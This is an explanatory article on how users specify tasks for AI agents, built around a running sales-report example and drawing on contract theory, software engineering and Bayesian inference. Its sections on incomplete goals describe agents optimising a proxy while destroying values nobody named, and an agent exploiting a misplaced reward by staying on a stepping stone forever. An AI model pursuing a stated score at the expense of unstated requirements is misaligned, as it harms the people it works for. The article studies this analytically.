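# Specifying tasks for AI agents through demonstrations, questions and feedback

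## What specifying a task for an AI agent involves

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in a series of steps, using software tools. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. The tools turn some of the model's output into actions, such as searching a database, changing a file or sending an email. Specifying a task means giving the agent enough information to produce the work the user wants. People mostly do this by typing a request in ordinary language, but they can also show the agent examples, answer its questions or correct its work.

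Definitions of "agent" vary. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted down this one at a conference held by the AI company Anthropic: "Agents are models using tools in a loop". The model reads the request and writes a tool call, for instance a database query. A surrounding program, the harness, runs the query and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model writes a closing message or reaches a limit on steps. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* contrasts this with a workflow, in which a programmer sets the order of the steps beforehand. In an agent, the model chooses the steps, so it also settles whatever the request left open.

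### A request for a sales report

Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to "prepare the monthly sales report". The agent can read the company's records, write to its shared drive and send email. The manager has made this report by hand for years and will accept it only if it meets at least six conditions that the request leaves out:

1. Leave out returned orders, and the test orders that the web team places.
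2. Take the figures from the finance department's ledger. The sales team keeps its own spreadsheet, which nobody reconciles.
3. Count an order in the month of its invoice, even if the customer placed it earlier.
4. Add up first, then round the totals to whole dollars. (Three orders of $10.40 come to $31 this way, and to $30 if the agent rounds each one before adding.)
5. Save the report as a new file in the finance folder, without overwriting last month's.
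6. Email it to the regional managers and nobody else. The address list called "Sales" also contains two outside distributors, who must not see the profit margins.

A *requirement* is a condition the finished work must meet for the user to accept it. *Stated requirements* are those in the request, here little more than "a sales report" and "monthly". The six above are *unstated requirements*. The *specification gap* is the difference between the stated requirements and everything the task requires.

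Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) express this idea as a formula in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*. The requirements of a task are R = {r₁, …, rₙ}, where each rᵢ is a check on the finished state x of the work that returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The outcome is the product U(x) = r₁(x) × … × rₙ(x). One zero makes the product zero, so a report that is right in every other respect but goes to the distributors scores no better than no report. Real managers are often more lenient (a rounding slip might pass), but the formula shows why several small omissions are worse than they look. An agent that guessed each of the six requirements correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others, would get all six right only about 26% of the time.

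A request can leave a requirement unstated by being ambiguous or by omitting it. "Monthly" could mean orders placed in September or orders invoiced in September, and a careful reader could notice both readings. Nothing in the request hints at returns. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) calls a request like "monthly" ambiguous and reserves "underspecified" for a request that states the problem clearly but omits something needed to solve it. Omissions are harder to detect because there is no ambiguous word to notice. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts both as underspecification. The distinction makes little difference to the manager, since the agent lacks the requirement either way.

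Huang and colleagues also sort the missing information by whether it concerns the goal, context or constraints. In the sales report, the rounding rule belongs to the goal, the choice of ledger to the context, and the ban on emailing distributors to the constraints. Their test tasks include a similar sales report. The complete version specifies which tool returns the authoritative data and includes a sample output with returns excluded and totals by region. An incomplete version still requires a report that complies with company policy, but omits the data source, how to submit the result and the names of the output files. They score completion of the work separately from compliance with the constraints, which makes sense because an agent can produce a flawless report and still send it to the wrong people.

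Sometimes the user does not know the requirement either. In the running example of Liu and colleagues, a checkout page keeps timing out and the user asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the response was lost, so a simple retry charges customers twice. The user did not know this when writing the request.

### Four ways to supply a requirement

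The manager can teach the agent the rule about returned orders in four ways, which differ in how much effort they take and when the agent learns it.

The manager can write these details down at the start. A fuller request might read: "Prepare the September sales report from the finance ledger, by invoice date. Leave out returns and test orders. Round only the totals, to whole dollars. Save it as a new file in the finance folder and email it to the regional managers and nobody else." Those 45 words take perhaps a minute to type. Thinking of them all takes longer, because the manager leaves out returns every month by habit and would have to notice the habit before describing it. *Alloy* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about routine web tasks, which people know how to do but find hard to describe in detail. Giving a written request with no examples of the work is called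 *zero-shot prompting*.

A *demonstration* shows the agent the work instead, and there are two rather different kinds. An *example* is a finished piece of work, or an input with its right output. Here it would be August's report, ideally with August's ledger. If the file is at hand, providing it takes the manager almost no effort, as long as August's report was correct. A *recorded demonstration* records the steps a person took. The manager has to do the whole job once more, preparing one report by hand while software logs the clicks and typing, as Li and colleagues' system does in a web browser.

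An agent receives both examples and recordings before it starts, but they show different requirements. August's report shows the layout, and comparing it with August's ledger would show that the returns are missing, though the file may not show who received it. A recording captures the filter on returns, the folder and the addresses in the email. It does not show whether the manager left the distributors out on purpose.

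A *clarifying question* is a question the agent asks the user about a requirement, before or during the work. "Should returned orders count towards the total?" takes a few seconds to answer, and the manager doesn't need to have thought of the issue beforehand. But the manager has to be reachable, and answering twenty such questions would take more of the manager's time than writing the long request. The agent also has to recognise that there is something to ask. Huang and colleagues count only explicit requests to the user or controller for information or permission as clarification, so an agent checking its own arithmetic does not qualify.

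There is less agreement on when the agent should ask questions. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a test in which agents build software for a simulated client, the agent has to ask all its questions before it writes any code. Anthropic describes agents that pause partway through a task, at a checkpoint or when something blocks them. Asking early prevents wasted work, but a later question can draw on what the agent has found in the meantime, such as forty ledger rows with the status "return".

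*Corrective feedback* is what the user says or changes after seeing the agent's work. The manager writes "returns are in here, take them out", or deletes the rows and fixes the total directly. The manager doesn't need to foresee the mistake but does have to check the total against something, because a total that includes returns looks much like one that excludes them. By the time the agent gets the feedback, it has already done the work and may have built other files on the mistake.

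The agent can also pick up a requirement without the manager's help. If August's report and ledger are in the finance folder, an agent may work out the rule on returns by comparing them. *π-Bench* (2026), a test of personal assistants, tracks whether the agent meets each unstated requirement unprompted, asks about it, or leaves the user to volunteer it. Outside a test, it is also possible that nobody notices the requirement and the wrong total ends up in a board presentation.

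The *specification* therefore includes more than the request. It is all the information about the requirements that the agent gets from words, examples, answers and corrections.

### Prompting and training

All of these methods add to what the model reads, which is called its prompt or context. They don't change the model's *weights*, the internal numbers that determine what text it produces from what it reads. With August's report in the prompt, the model can follow the same pattern for September. Researchers call this in-context learning, or few-shot prompting when the prompt contains a handful of examples. In a new session without August's report, the pattern is gone unless someone has saved it where the agent will read it again. One way to save it is as a *skill*, a reusable description of a procedure that an agent loads when the task recurs.

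Training changes a model's weights. A developer typically collects many examples, runs the model on them and adjusts the weights slightly so that its output moves closer to the examples or to answers that people have rated highly. The change lasts across sessions and affects everyone who uses that version of the model. Training requires data, computing power and access to the weights, which a sales manager rarely has.

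Researchers use the terms "learning from demonstrations" and "learning from human feedback" for both training and prompting, which can be confusing. A model's improvement after training on ten thousand recordings is weak evidence about what happens when a manager puts one recording into a prompt. Training does affect prompting indirectly, since it shapes what a model assumes when a prompt leaves something out and how readily it asks questions. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic states that it trains its Claude models to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous.

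### Why the gap matters more for an agent than for a chatbot

If the manager pastes the ledger into a chatbot and asks for the report, the chatbot replies with text, and the manager has a chance to notice the returns before anything else happens. An agent reads the ledger, filters it, adds up the rows, writes the file and sends the email, and the manager may look only at the end. If the agent fails to filter out the returns, the regional totals, the growth rates and the sentence congratulating the northern office may all be wrong. Anthropic lists this potential for compounding errors among the drawbacks of letting agents work autonomously.

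Supervising each step helps less than one might expect. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asks users to approve every action by default, but they can turn this off and interrupt when something looks wrong. A manager who approves "read the ledger" doesn't learn how the agent will treat returns. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), agents also produce intermediate actions faster than users can meaningfully review them, and being able to specify less, one of the main attractions of agents, raises the risk of consequential actions that nobody foresaw.

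Some steps are also irreversible. The manager can recalculate a total and can probably restore an overwritten file from a backup, but cannot take back the profit margins once the distributors have them. Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) attributes the incidents it discusses to agents with tools for such actions, which let them send emails, run code and modify databases. Corrective feedback would come too late to prevent the first violation of the rule about distributors, so the agent needs the rule before it sends anything. A cautious manager could add "save a draft, send nothing" to the request, which would prevent the worst outcome even with all six requirements left unstated.

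Agents have one advantage here over a chatbot that sees only the conversation, because they can open last month's file or look up who is on the address list. How often they do so and draw the right conclusion is an empirical question.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Theoretical work concerns what a learner could in principle infer from a given set of examples, words or answers. Its conclusions depend on assumptions about the teacher, such as that the manager picked August's report because it was typical.

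Records of real use show what people type and what they add later. *SWE-chat* (2026), for example, collects sessions between hundreds of users and their coding agents. Such records cannot show how a session would have gone with a fuller request, and they may not reveal a requirement that neither the user nor the agent noticed.

Experiments in which people teach other people can directly compare showing with telling and measure how much effort each takes from the teacher. Because the learner is a person, applying the results to a language model requires further argument.

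Experiments on models and agents can hold the task fixed and change only the specification. Researchers can compare examples with instructions, or test whether adding a recorded demonstration helps an agent operate software better. They can also take information away. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) removes or blurs details in complete research questions and scores the answers against the original question. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) rewrites detailed reports of software faults to resemble what programmers actually type, which can be as terse as "this crashes on empty input—fix it". These studies can isolate the effect of a missing detail, but only for requirements that somebody wrote down for the scoring.

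Tests with a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the user and holds information the agent lacks, can show whether an agent asks questions, what it asks about, and whether it uses the replies. The results depend heavily on how the simulated user is designed. The client in *SWE-Clar* answers from the complete requirements, and another model checks each reply before the agent sees it. The user in *π-Bench* eventually supplies whatever the agent failed to ask about. Liu and colleagues' simulated user starts with a partial understanding and revises it only after seeing what is wrong with the delivered work. All of these simulated users are available to reply, whereas a real manager may be in a meeting when the question about returns arrives, so the tests are better evidence of how agents behave than of how managers do.

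## Why requirements are hard to state in advance

The sales manager typed five words and left out six requirements. Haste explains only part of this, because people omit requirements for at least four reasons, and extra time helps with only some of them. A requirement may be *forgotten* (the manager knows it but doesn't think of it), *tacit* (the manager applies it every month but can't put it into words), *unknown* (the manager doesn't know it exists) or *unformed* (the manager hasn't decided yet).

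### Forgotten requirements

If a colleague asked whether returned orders count, the manager would say no at once, but the rule doesn't come to mind while typing. Economists and legal scholars have long studied this kind of omission in contracts, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies their work to AI. People who draft contracts don't think of every circumstance that could matter. They also stop early on purpose, because finding and writing down further terms takes effort. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither party means it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

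The returns, the test orders and the distributors on the address list are all examples of this. Stopping the list of requirements early is also often sensible, because a manager who tried to write down everything that would make the report unacceptable, such as deleting the ledger, would never finish.

### Tacit requirements

In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) argued that people can know things they are unable to put into words. Someone can know how to ride a bicycle, for example, without being able to say how they keep their balance. According to Polanyi, we can describe what we attend to directly, but we know other things only by relying on them while attending to something else, and we are "uncertain, or entirely ignorant" of them. Attending wholly to one of these details destroys its meaning, so trying harder to describe it may not help.

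The sales report involves little tacit knowledge. Each of the six requirements fits into a sentence, which suggests that none of them is tacit, but the judgements around them may be. The manager may recognise a test order at a glance from something about the name and the amount, and may sense when a total is odd enough to ring the finance department. If the manager wrote down a rule for either judgement, it would probably be a poor one.

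Builders of expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, ran into the same difficulty. In *No Silver Bullet*, the computer scientist Frederick Brooks (1986) thought they needed "articulate, self-analytical experts who know why they do things", and efficient techniques for extracting what those experts knew. This doesn't establish how much of ordinary work is tacit. Polanyi argues from everyday skills and doesn't measure this, and it is easy to assume that people can't explain something when they have just never had to. A patient interviewer might discover, for example, that all the web team's test orders ship to head office.

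### Unknown requirements

In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user who asked for a payment retry could not have found the missing requirement just by thinking about the task, because it was in the payment records.

Brooks's account of software suggests that such cases will be common. A physicist can hope to find a few principles behind a complicated phenomenon, but a programmer has to fit software to systems and institutions that different people designed. Much of that complexity is arbitrary, so nobody can work it out from general knowledge. Suppose the finance department introduced a separate code for partial returns in September and didn't tell the sales team. The manager can't mention the code in the request, and if the agent asks how to recognise a return, the manager will confidently give an answer that is out of date.

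Liu and colleagues examined 100 sessions between users and coding agents and judged that 52% of the useful requirements users added later could have come from the project. This suggests that projects contain much of what requests omit. It doesn't show that users were unaware of those requirements. The manager knows the rule about returns, for example, even though it could also be recovered from August's files. Software projects also tend to keep better records than most offices.

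### Unformed requirements

A manager may not know whether a report should compare September with August or with September of last year until both versions are on the screen. Psychologists have found that people often work out what they prefer when they are asked. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews the evidence, much of which comes from gambling.

In a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people two bets, played with chips worth 25 cents. The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets were worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when the experimenters asked people for the lowest price they would accept for each bet, the long shot got the higher price about 88% of the time. Even among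 people who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

The economists Grether and Plott set out to discredit this finding. They listed thirteen possible objections, but the reversals still appeared in their controlled experiments. A later study found a similar reversal in choices about road safety, which involved no gambling. Asked to choose between two programmes, 67% of people picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of the choices implied by their answers favoured that programme.

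Slovic concludes that people construct such preferences when asked, rather than reading them off a "master list" in the head, so the way of asking affects the answer. He limits this claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. Two later studies eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A manager who has made the same report for years has had plenty of repetition and feedback, so the six requirements are probably stable, though the same manager's wishes for a new sales dashboard may not be.

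Constructed preferences can also be short-lived. Simon et al. (2008) found that changes in people's preferences while they were deciding had faded after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. A request the manager makes while looking at one draft may therefore not apply every month.

### Why software engineers doubt complete specifications

Clients have been giving programmers underspecified work for decades. Brooks argued that the hardest single part of building software is deciding precisely what to build, and that the client usually doesn't know which questions need answers. Even "make the new system work like our old manual one" is too simple, because nobody wants exactly that. Similarly, a sales manager who tells an agent to "do it the way I do it" presumably doesn't want it to copy the typing errors. Brooks also claimed that no client, even with an engineer's help,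 can specify a modern software product completely and correctly before trying some versions of it.

Brooks's remedy was the prototype, a rough version that the client can try. He argued from experience and offered no measurements. As he describes them, prototypes usually perform the main task and ignore the exceptions, which is a problem when specifying tasks for agents. Returns, test orders and distributors are all exceptions, so a manager could approve a prototype of the report without thinking of any of them.

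Swartout and Balzer (1982), in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, explain why a specification keeps changing after the work has begun. First, the available technology can force a change. A programmer who stores a growing list in a fixed-size block of memory has given it a maximum length, which the specification may never have mentioned. Second, a choice made during the work can suggest an addition. A programmer who builds an editor's search command from an existing pattern-matching routine may find that the routine handles wild cards, and the client may then want them. In the sales report example, if the email system rejects large attachments, the report has to go out as a link and somebody has to decide who can open it, a requirement that was unknown when the work began. Or the agent might find that the ledger lists product lines, and the manager might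 then decide to have a breakdown by product line, a requirement that was unformed until then.

Berry and Wing (1984) offer a less drastic reading. They observe that two opposite methods have produced good software, one starting with a written specification and the other with a prototype. In both, the implementation is the second time somebody thinks carefully about the problem, and they propose that this may matter more than the choice of method. If they are right, delegation has a drawback that is easy to miss. A manager who delegates the report thinks about the task once, briefly, and leaves the second pass to the agent, whereas preparing it by hand would involve thinking about returns while filtering them out.

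### What fills the gaps in contracts

The problem would be solved by what economists call a *complete contingent contract*, which specifies what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that people can't write one, for much the same reasons that developers can't write a perfect reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour during training. Some contracts are deliberately incomplete because the parties expect to renegotiate once they know more, or to let a court fill in a term later with better information.

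People often sign incomplete contracts and still mostly get what they wanted. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this with the example of a worker paid for each box carried across a room. If a vase stands in the way, a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. A human worker will walk around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because the contract also has *implied terms*, which come from law and custom. A worker who broke the vase could lose money, the job or a good reputation, and would probably be embarrassed. Both sides know this when they sign, so they don't have to list everything breakable.

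They don't recommend giving machines a fixed list of such norms. The vase may not matter if the boxes contain urgent medical equipment, but it matters a great deal if the patients hold it sacred. The machine would need a way to find out what the people concerned would accept.

The paper dates from 2018 and concerns systems trained on a reward for one task. An agent built on a language model has an advantage over the box-carrying robot because its training text contains a great deal about what people do and don't break. But that text doesn't cover the customs of the particular office where the agent is used, which a new employee would pick up informally.

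Adding a requirement to a request can make the work worse if the agent meets it at the expense of something the request leaves out. Teachers' pay is a similar case from the same literature. If a school pays by pupils' test scores, teachers may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary can work better, even though test scores are easy to put into a contract.

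### A model of an incomplete goal

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this worry mathematically. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each thing a person values. The person's utility U(s) increases with every number. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C also increases with every number. Past some point, then, having more of one thing means having less of another. The person can name only J of the L things, where J < L. The agent then keeps raising a score that depends only on those J things, as far as resources permit.

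If the agent settles in a final state, everything the person didn't name ends up at its lowest possible value. If one unnamed thing were above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources for something named. That would raise the score, so the state wouldn't be final.

The main theorem gives two conditions under which this is certain to do harm. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level u, the possible states with U(s) ≥ u form a compact set.) The second is that at least one unnamed thing can fall low enough. Utility then ends up below any chosen level, whichever J things the person named and whatever method the agent uses.

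The paper's example is a website that ranks posts. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is their sum. The squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. The designer names only revenue and engagement. As an illustration, let the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and suppose none can fall below zero:

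| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Agent's score | Designer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, while the utility rises at first and then falls below where it started, so early results would have given the designer no reason for concern.

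This model does not fit the sales report very well. Most of the manager's requirements are pass or fail, and leaving out returns does not interfere with correct rounding. The agent also stops when the report is finished. The model suits a request such as "raise sales in the north as much as you can", where each additional sale may reduce profit margin or goodwill. It also assumes that the agent disregards anything the request doesn't name, as the box-carrying robot does.

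Small errors can do as much damage as omissions. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case in which a goal has a reward of M and a stepping stone towards it is mistakenly given a reward of M/20. The agent can then get the most reward by staying on the stepping stone forever, because reaching the goal commits it to a very long time in an ordinary state. The paper uses deliberately extreme numbers, so its result shows that this can happen but not how often.

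### What updating the goal changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person look at the state of the world at regular intervals and change the goal or switch the agent off. This isn't enough by itself. In the worst case, the agent ruins something the goal doesn't name for a tiny gain before the first check, so the person is safe only if they never start the agent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the agent reduces unnamed things only as far as this serves the named ones.

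Under that assumption, the person should name the J things with the highest *sensitivity*, defined as the gain in utility per unit of resource, (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ). Small enough steps then always raise utility. On the website, the sensitivity of each thing is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for the other two, so the designer named the right pair. Midway, all four are at 0.1 and the designer should stop. A little later, diversity and well-being have the higher sensitivity, so the original goal is now wrong even though it was right when the designer wrote it.

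The guarantee requires the agent to act slowly enough for the person to react, and the person to see the things that weren't named and know how much they matter. An agent that prepares and emails a report in two minutes doesn't meet the first condition unless somebody makes it pause. The second condition is no easier to meet, because a wrong total can look right.

Another solution is to keep the agent from affecting anything that hasn't been named, so that every gain in the score is a real gain. The instruction "Save a draft, send nothing" is a crude version of this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult in general, because the agent would have to protect a large set of things that nobody has listed. Combining both methods leads in theory to the best possible state, but it requires the assumptions of both.

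### Do shared defaults make most omissions harmless?

Most unstated requirements, however, cause no trouble, because any competent reader fills them in. People also give up requirements when insisting on them is expensive. Brooks recalls that companies refused to use standard payroll programs in the 1950s and 1960s because their needs were too specialised, but were buying them by the 1980s. Their needs hadn't become simpler. A custom program had seemed reasonable when the computer cost $2 million, but companies couldn't justify one for a $50,000 computer, so they adapted their payroll to the software.

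The objection has merit when requirements are forgotten. A sensible agent might well meet three of the manager's six requirements without being told: leave out test orders, round after adding and avoid overwriting last month's file. If it got those three right for certain, and each of the others with probability 0.8, its chance of getting all six right would rise from 26% to 51%, which is a large improvement but still only about even. The remaining three (the finance ledger, the invoice date and the distributors) depend on how this company works.

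A model can guess some tacit requirements but not others. It can learn widely shared skills from text without anyone stating the rules, such as how a business report normally reads, but it has had no chance to learn how this manager spots an odd total. With unknown requirements, even a reasonable default can do harm, as when retrying a failed payment charged the customers twice. A model can't correctly guess an unformed requirement because it doesn't exist yet, though the manager may be content with whatever the agent chooses. How often models guess omitted requirements should therefore depend heavily on which kind the researchers removed.

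### Can some tasks be specified fully?

It seems possible to specify some tasks completely. Brooks gives the examples of sorting and certain differential equations, for which programs could already generate a solution from a description of the problem. Such problems have few parameters, many methods of solution, and explicit rules for choosing a method.

*The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on AI-generated code, recommends writing down properties that must hold for every input and testing them on thousands of random ones. Its example for sorting checks that each item in the result is no larger than the next, but a function that always returns an empty list would pass. A full specification must also require the result to contain the same items as the input, which was easy to forget even in this textbook case. For larger programs, the essay warns that a complete formal specification is often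 longer and harder to write than the program. Brooks had earlier made the related point that a proof can only establish that a program meets its specification.

Sorting is easy to specify because three of the four reasons don't apply. Mathematicians have already put the task into words, and it doesn't depend on facts about a company or on anyone's taste. The writer can still forget a requirement, but a second reader can usually catch the omission. The objection is therefore right about tasks like sorting, but it doesn't show that the four reasons are weaker for other tasks. Parts of the sales report are also easy to specify, such as the rounding rule, which the manager could turn into an automatic check. A recurring task may also be almost fully specified after a year of corrections, though the specification will need updating when the finance department changes its codes again.

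### Which remedy suits which reason

Clarifying questions work best for forgotten requirements. The manager knows the answer and needs only a reminder, which a checklist or last month's report might provide just as well. Questions are much less useful for the other kinds of requirements because they can recover only what the user already knows.

For tacit requirements, the agent needs to see how a person applies the judgement, through examples or a recorded demonstration. Questions can still work if they are about a specific case rather than a general rule. For example, a manager can say whether the order in row 212 is a test order even without being able to define the term. Corrective feedback relies on the same ability, since people can often tell that something is wrong before they can explain why.

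The agent has to investigate unknown requirements by reading the ledger, checking the payment logs or asking somebody in finance. Neither August's report nor the manager will help with a code that finance introduced in September.

A manager who has not yet formed a requirement needs something to react to, such as two layouts side by side or a quick draft. If asked too early, the manager has to invent an answer, and the wording of the question may influence it. Slovic quotes a suggestion that people who ask about values should think of themselves as architects rather than archaeologists, because they are helping to build the answer. Corrections are useful, but people who grade a series of outputs sometimes change their criteria as they go. Simon et al.'s results are also a reason not to save a new preference as a permanent rule after one session.

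The agent can't tell from the request alone which remedy to use, because an omission looks the same whatever its cause. It can learn more from the manager's reply to a first question. "No, leave returns out" answers the question. "I know one when I see one" is a reason to ask for examples, "no idea, ask finance" is a reason to look elsewhere, and "let me see it both ways" is a reason to make two drafts.

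## What a learner can infer from examples, instructions, answers and corrections

Examples, instructions, answers and corrections are all evidence about a rule that the agent can't see directly. Probability theory can be used to calculate how much an ideal learner could conclude from such evidence. Agents built on language models don't normally do these calculations, but the results still show why a learner can infer a lot from some signals and almost nothing from others.

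The learner updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule:

P(θ | x) ∝ P(x | θ) P(θ)

Here θ (theta) is one candidate for what the user wants, such as "leave out returned orders", and x is whatever the learner has observed. P(θ), the *prior*, is how probable the candidate was before the observation. P(x | θ), the *likelihood*, is how probable the observation would be if the candidate were right. P(θ | x), the *posterior*, is the candidate's probability after the observation. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The learner multiplies likelihood by prior for every candidate, then scales the results so they add to 1. A candidate's probability therefore rises only if the observation was more probable under that candidate than under its rivals on average.

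### One deleted row

A colleague of the sales manager deletes one row, a €40 refund, from a list of transactions and asks an agent to treat future lists the same way. The agent considers two rules, "drop refunds" and "drop rows under €50", and gives each a probability of 0.5.

Suppose both rules covered only this row. A user following either rule would have deleted exactly this row, so both likelihoods are 1 and the probabilities stay at 0.5. The demonstration was complete and correct, but the agent still can't tell which rule to apply next month.

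Suppose the archive has 10 refunds and 40 rows under €50, and the user picked this row at random from the rows that fit their rule. The chance of picking it was 1 in 10 if the rule is "drop refunds" and 1 in 40 if the rule is "drop rows under €50". Multiplying by the priors gives 0.05 and 0.0125, which scale to 0.8 and 0.2. The narrower rule becomes more probable because it made this row a more likely pick. Psychologists call this assumption about how examples are picked *strong sampling*. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, write it as P(d | h) = 1/|h|, where d is an example that fits the hypothesis h and |h| is the number of examples that fit.

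Rows that the user left alone are evidence too. If the original list also contained a €300 refund and the user kept it, a user who never overlooks a row can't have been following the rule "drop refunds". If the user overlooks one in twenty of the rows that should be dropped, the rule still has a probability of just under 5%. So the agent needs to know what else was on the list and why the user chose that row.

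### Demonstrations by people who make mistakes

In reinforcement learning, a program searches for behaviour that scores well on a reward function. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function from observed behaviour. Knowing the goal is more useful than copying the behaviour when circumstances change. For example, an agent that only copied the colleague's clicks might delete row 17 every month, whatever it contained.

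People don't always pick the best course of action, so researchers often assume that a demonstrator is nearly rational:

P(τ | θ) ∝ exp(β U(τ; θ))

The symbol τ (tau) stands for the steps the person took, and U(τ; θ) measures how good those steps are if θ is what the person wants. β (beta) measures how reliably the person chooses better steps over worse ones. If one way of doing the task is one unit better than another, a person with β = 1 is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it as the other, and a person with β = 3 is about 20 times as likely. With β = 0, the person acts at random and the learner can infer nothing.

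Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, varied the β that a learner assumed in a simulated navigation task and found that the learner did best with an intermediate value. Many goals share the same best route, so a demonstrator has little room to signal which goal applies when the learner assumes a very high β and so expects perfection.

### Instructions, answers and corrections as choices

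Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend the same model to other signals by treating each one as a choice. The learner has to work out which options the person had and what behaviour each option stands for. If the person chose c from a set of options C, the likelihood is

P(c | θ) = exp(β U(c; θ)) / Σ exp(β U(c′; θ)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. For an option that isn't itself a way of doing the task, such as a sentence, U is the average value of the behaviour it stands for. The set of options depends on the signal:

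| What the user does | What the user could have done instead |
|---|---|
| Demonstrates the task | Done it in any other way |
| Gives an instruction | Given a different instruction |
| Picks one of two drafts | Picked the other |
| Edits the agent's result | Left it as it was |
| Stops the agent | Let it continue |

The simplest way for a learner to interpret an *instruction* is to rule out every candidate that contradicts it. "Keep all sales, however small" would have zero likelihood if the rule were "drop rows under €50", so all the probability moves to "drop refunds". But this literal reading can rule out too little. As Jeon and colleagues point out, a robot that stands still obeys "Do not go into the water". Yet a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. A learner can work this out by considering the other instructions the person might have given, which linguists call *pragmatic*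 reasoning.

An *answer* works in a similar way, with the question setting the options. Suppose the agent gives "drop refunds" a probability of 80% and the other rule 20%, and asks whether to remove a €12 sale as well. If the user misreads such questions one time in twenty, a "no" raises the probability of "drop refunds" to about 99%, while a "yes" lowers it only to about 17%.

Suppose the agent has applied "drop rows under €50" and the user puts the €12 sale back. This is a *correction*, which the user chose to make when they could have left the result alone. It fixes one row, but it is also evidence against the rule, so the agent should check the other small sales. A user who stops the agent altogether reveals less about what they wanted instead. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the choice of signal is also informative, since someone who stops the agent has decided that an edit wasn't enough.

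By the same reasoning, a user's silence is weak evidence that the result is acceptable. It is very weak if the user didn't check the result, or if fixing a fault would have taken more effort than it was worth.

The learner combines several signals by multiplying their likelihoods, which is correct only if the signals are independent once the rule is known. If a user deletes 40 rows with one click on a filter, they have made one choice, and an agent that treats it as 40 separate choices will become far too confident.

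### When a question is worth asking

After the random illustration, the agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to "drop refunds", so if it goes ahead without asking, it has a 0.2 chance of applying the wrong rule. If fixing that mistake would take the user 20 minutes, the expected loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4 minutes. A one-minute question that settles the rule would therefore save 3 minutes on average. If the chance of error were below 5%, the question would take more time than it saved.

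Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general version. Let b be the agent's current belief, and V(b) the expected value of the best action it could take on that belief. The value of a question q is

VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b),

where y is a possible answer and b_y is the belief the agent would hold after hearing it. The agent asks only if this exceeds c, the cost of asking. In the example, V(b) is −4 minutes and a reliable answer would raise it to 0. If the user misreads one question in twenty, the answer raises it only to −1. The question is then worth 3 minutes, or 2 after subtracting the minute it takes.

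Unlike a fixed confidence threshold, this rule depends on the stakes. An agent told to ask whenever it is less than 90% sure would interrupt the user even if a mistake took 20 seconds to fix, but at 95% it would not ask even if the mistake was sending the wrong email to the distributors. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, a correct medical diagnosis is worth ten times as much as a correct guess of an animal, so the same doubt justifies a much more burdensome question in the medical case.

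#### Information gain

A learner can also rank questions by how much uncertainty they remove. *Information gain* is the fall in *entropy* from the prior to the posterior. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) credits this measure to 1956 work by the statistician Dennis Lindley. Entropy, measured in bits, is −Σ P(θ) log₂ P(θ). It is 1 bit when two rules are equally likely, 0.72 bits when their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and 0 when the learner is certain. The random illustration therefore gave the agent 0.28 bits of information, and a reliable answer would give it the remaining 0.72.

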